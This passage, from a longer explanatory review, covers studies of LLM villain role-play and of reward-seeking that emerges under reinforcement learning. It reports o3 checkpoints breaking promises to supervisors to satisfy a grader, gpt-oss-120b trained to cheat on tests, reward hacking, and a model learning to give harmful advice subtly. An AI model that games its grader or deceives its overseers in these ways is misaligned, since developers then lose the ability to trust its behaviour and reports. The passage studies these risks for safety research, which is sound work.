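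Other results fit the safety-training explanation less well. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which are not known for unusually strict safety training, ranked last of the 18 models at playing villains. They placed below two versions of Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked 14th and 16th, even though the researchers report that models with strong safety training did especially badly. Models also lost about as many points for loyal characters as for manipulative ones, though no developer trains an assistant to avoid loyalty. Some of the difference between heroes and villains may come from how hard it is to portray a complicated personality.

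A direct test would compare each assistant with its base model. Yi and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so they can't separate the effects of safety training from those of pretraining. If safety training is mainly responsible, the models are disinclined to play villains well rather than unable to, and this could be easy to reverse. GPT-4.1's training on the hundred stories about insulted advisers suggests as much, because it learned from them to give harmful advice subtly and politely. Models in Yi and colleagues' test often replaced this kind of villainy with open hostility.

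A low score for villainy is also weak evidence that a model would be harmless. The test measures how faithfully a model portrays a fictional character, not whether the character's scheme would work. A model that played a poisoner unconvincingly could still plan well, and a real saboteur has no reason to sound like a villain. The scores also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how well the assistants of late 2026 would play these parts.

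### Agents that training rewards

Some dangerous agents could arise from reinforcement learning even if hardly any text describes them. During this training, a *grader*, usually an automated one, scores the model's work. The model may learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a program meant to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points. It had no concept of a grader, so it was not reward-seeking. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might refrain from cheating because it expects the grader to detect it.

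Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval usually behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy cheats much more than the second, the model is probably following the grader.

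The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points while the model trained on tasks meant to improve its abilities.

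The same pattern appeared with harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the size of the trend varied between tests. Training changed the model's behaviour comparatively little when the disagreement was between two parties other than the grader. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training it specifically to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

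These results may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji applied the method to public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and reported no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model well behind the frontier, so it may have had too little reinforcement learning or too little ability to reason about graders. The o3 versions also had no safety training, and such training could reduce the effect in a released product.

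Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The variety of tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works on only one kind of coding test gets less practice as the variety of tasks increases, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them.

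A simple calculation, not taken from either of these works, shows how quickly reward could overcome rarity. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a rewarded trait by 1.5. A trait that starts at odds of one to a hundred reaches even odds after about 11 rounds. A trait 10,000 times rarer, starting at one to a million, takes about 34 rounds, which is about three times as many.

Training can strengthen a trait only if the trait appears often enough. In the *Physics of RL* model, however, more diverse training can make up for a lower starting probability, so reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start.

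The strategies a model uses most at the start of reinforcement learning may still matter. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from Geodesic, the group that ran the alignment pretraining experiments, describes a "rich-get-richer" effect. A strategy the model already uses often has more chances to earn reward, so training strengthens it further. If honest work already solves most of the tasks, it could become so dominant that reward-seeking never spreads. This would give developers a reason to add text about well-behaved AIs before reinforcement learning begins. Nobody has yet shown that the inclinations Tice and colleagues produced would survive a long period of reinforcement learning.

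Højmark and colleagues' tests measure which side a model takes, not how skillfully it acts, since breaking a promise requires no particular skill. But a reward-seeker wouldn't have to learn its skill from text about reward-seekers. When a model guesses wrongly about what its grader wants, it usually scores lower, and training discourages the reasoning behind the guess, while good guesses earn reward and become more common. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model both more inclined to seek reward and better at getting it, even if the pretraining text contained almost no examples of such an agent.
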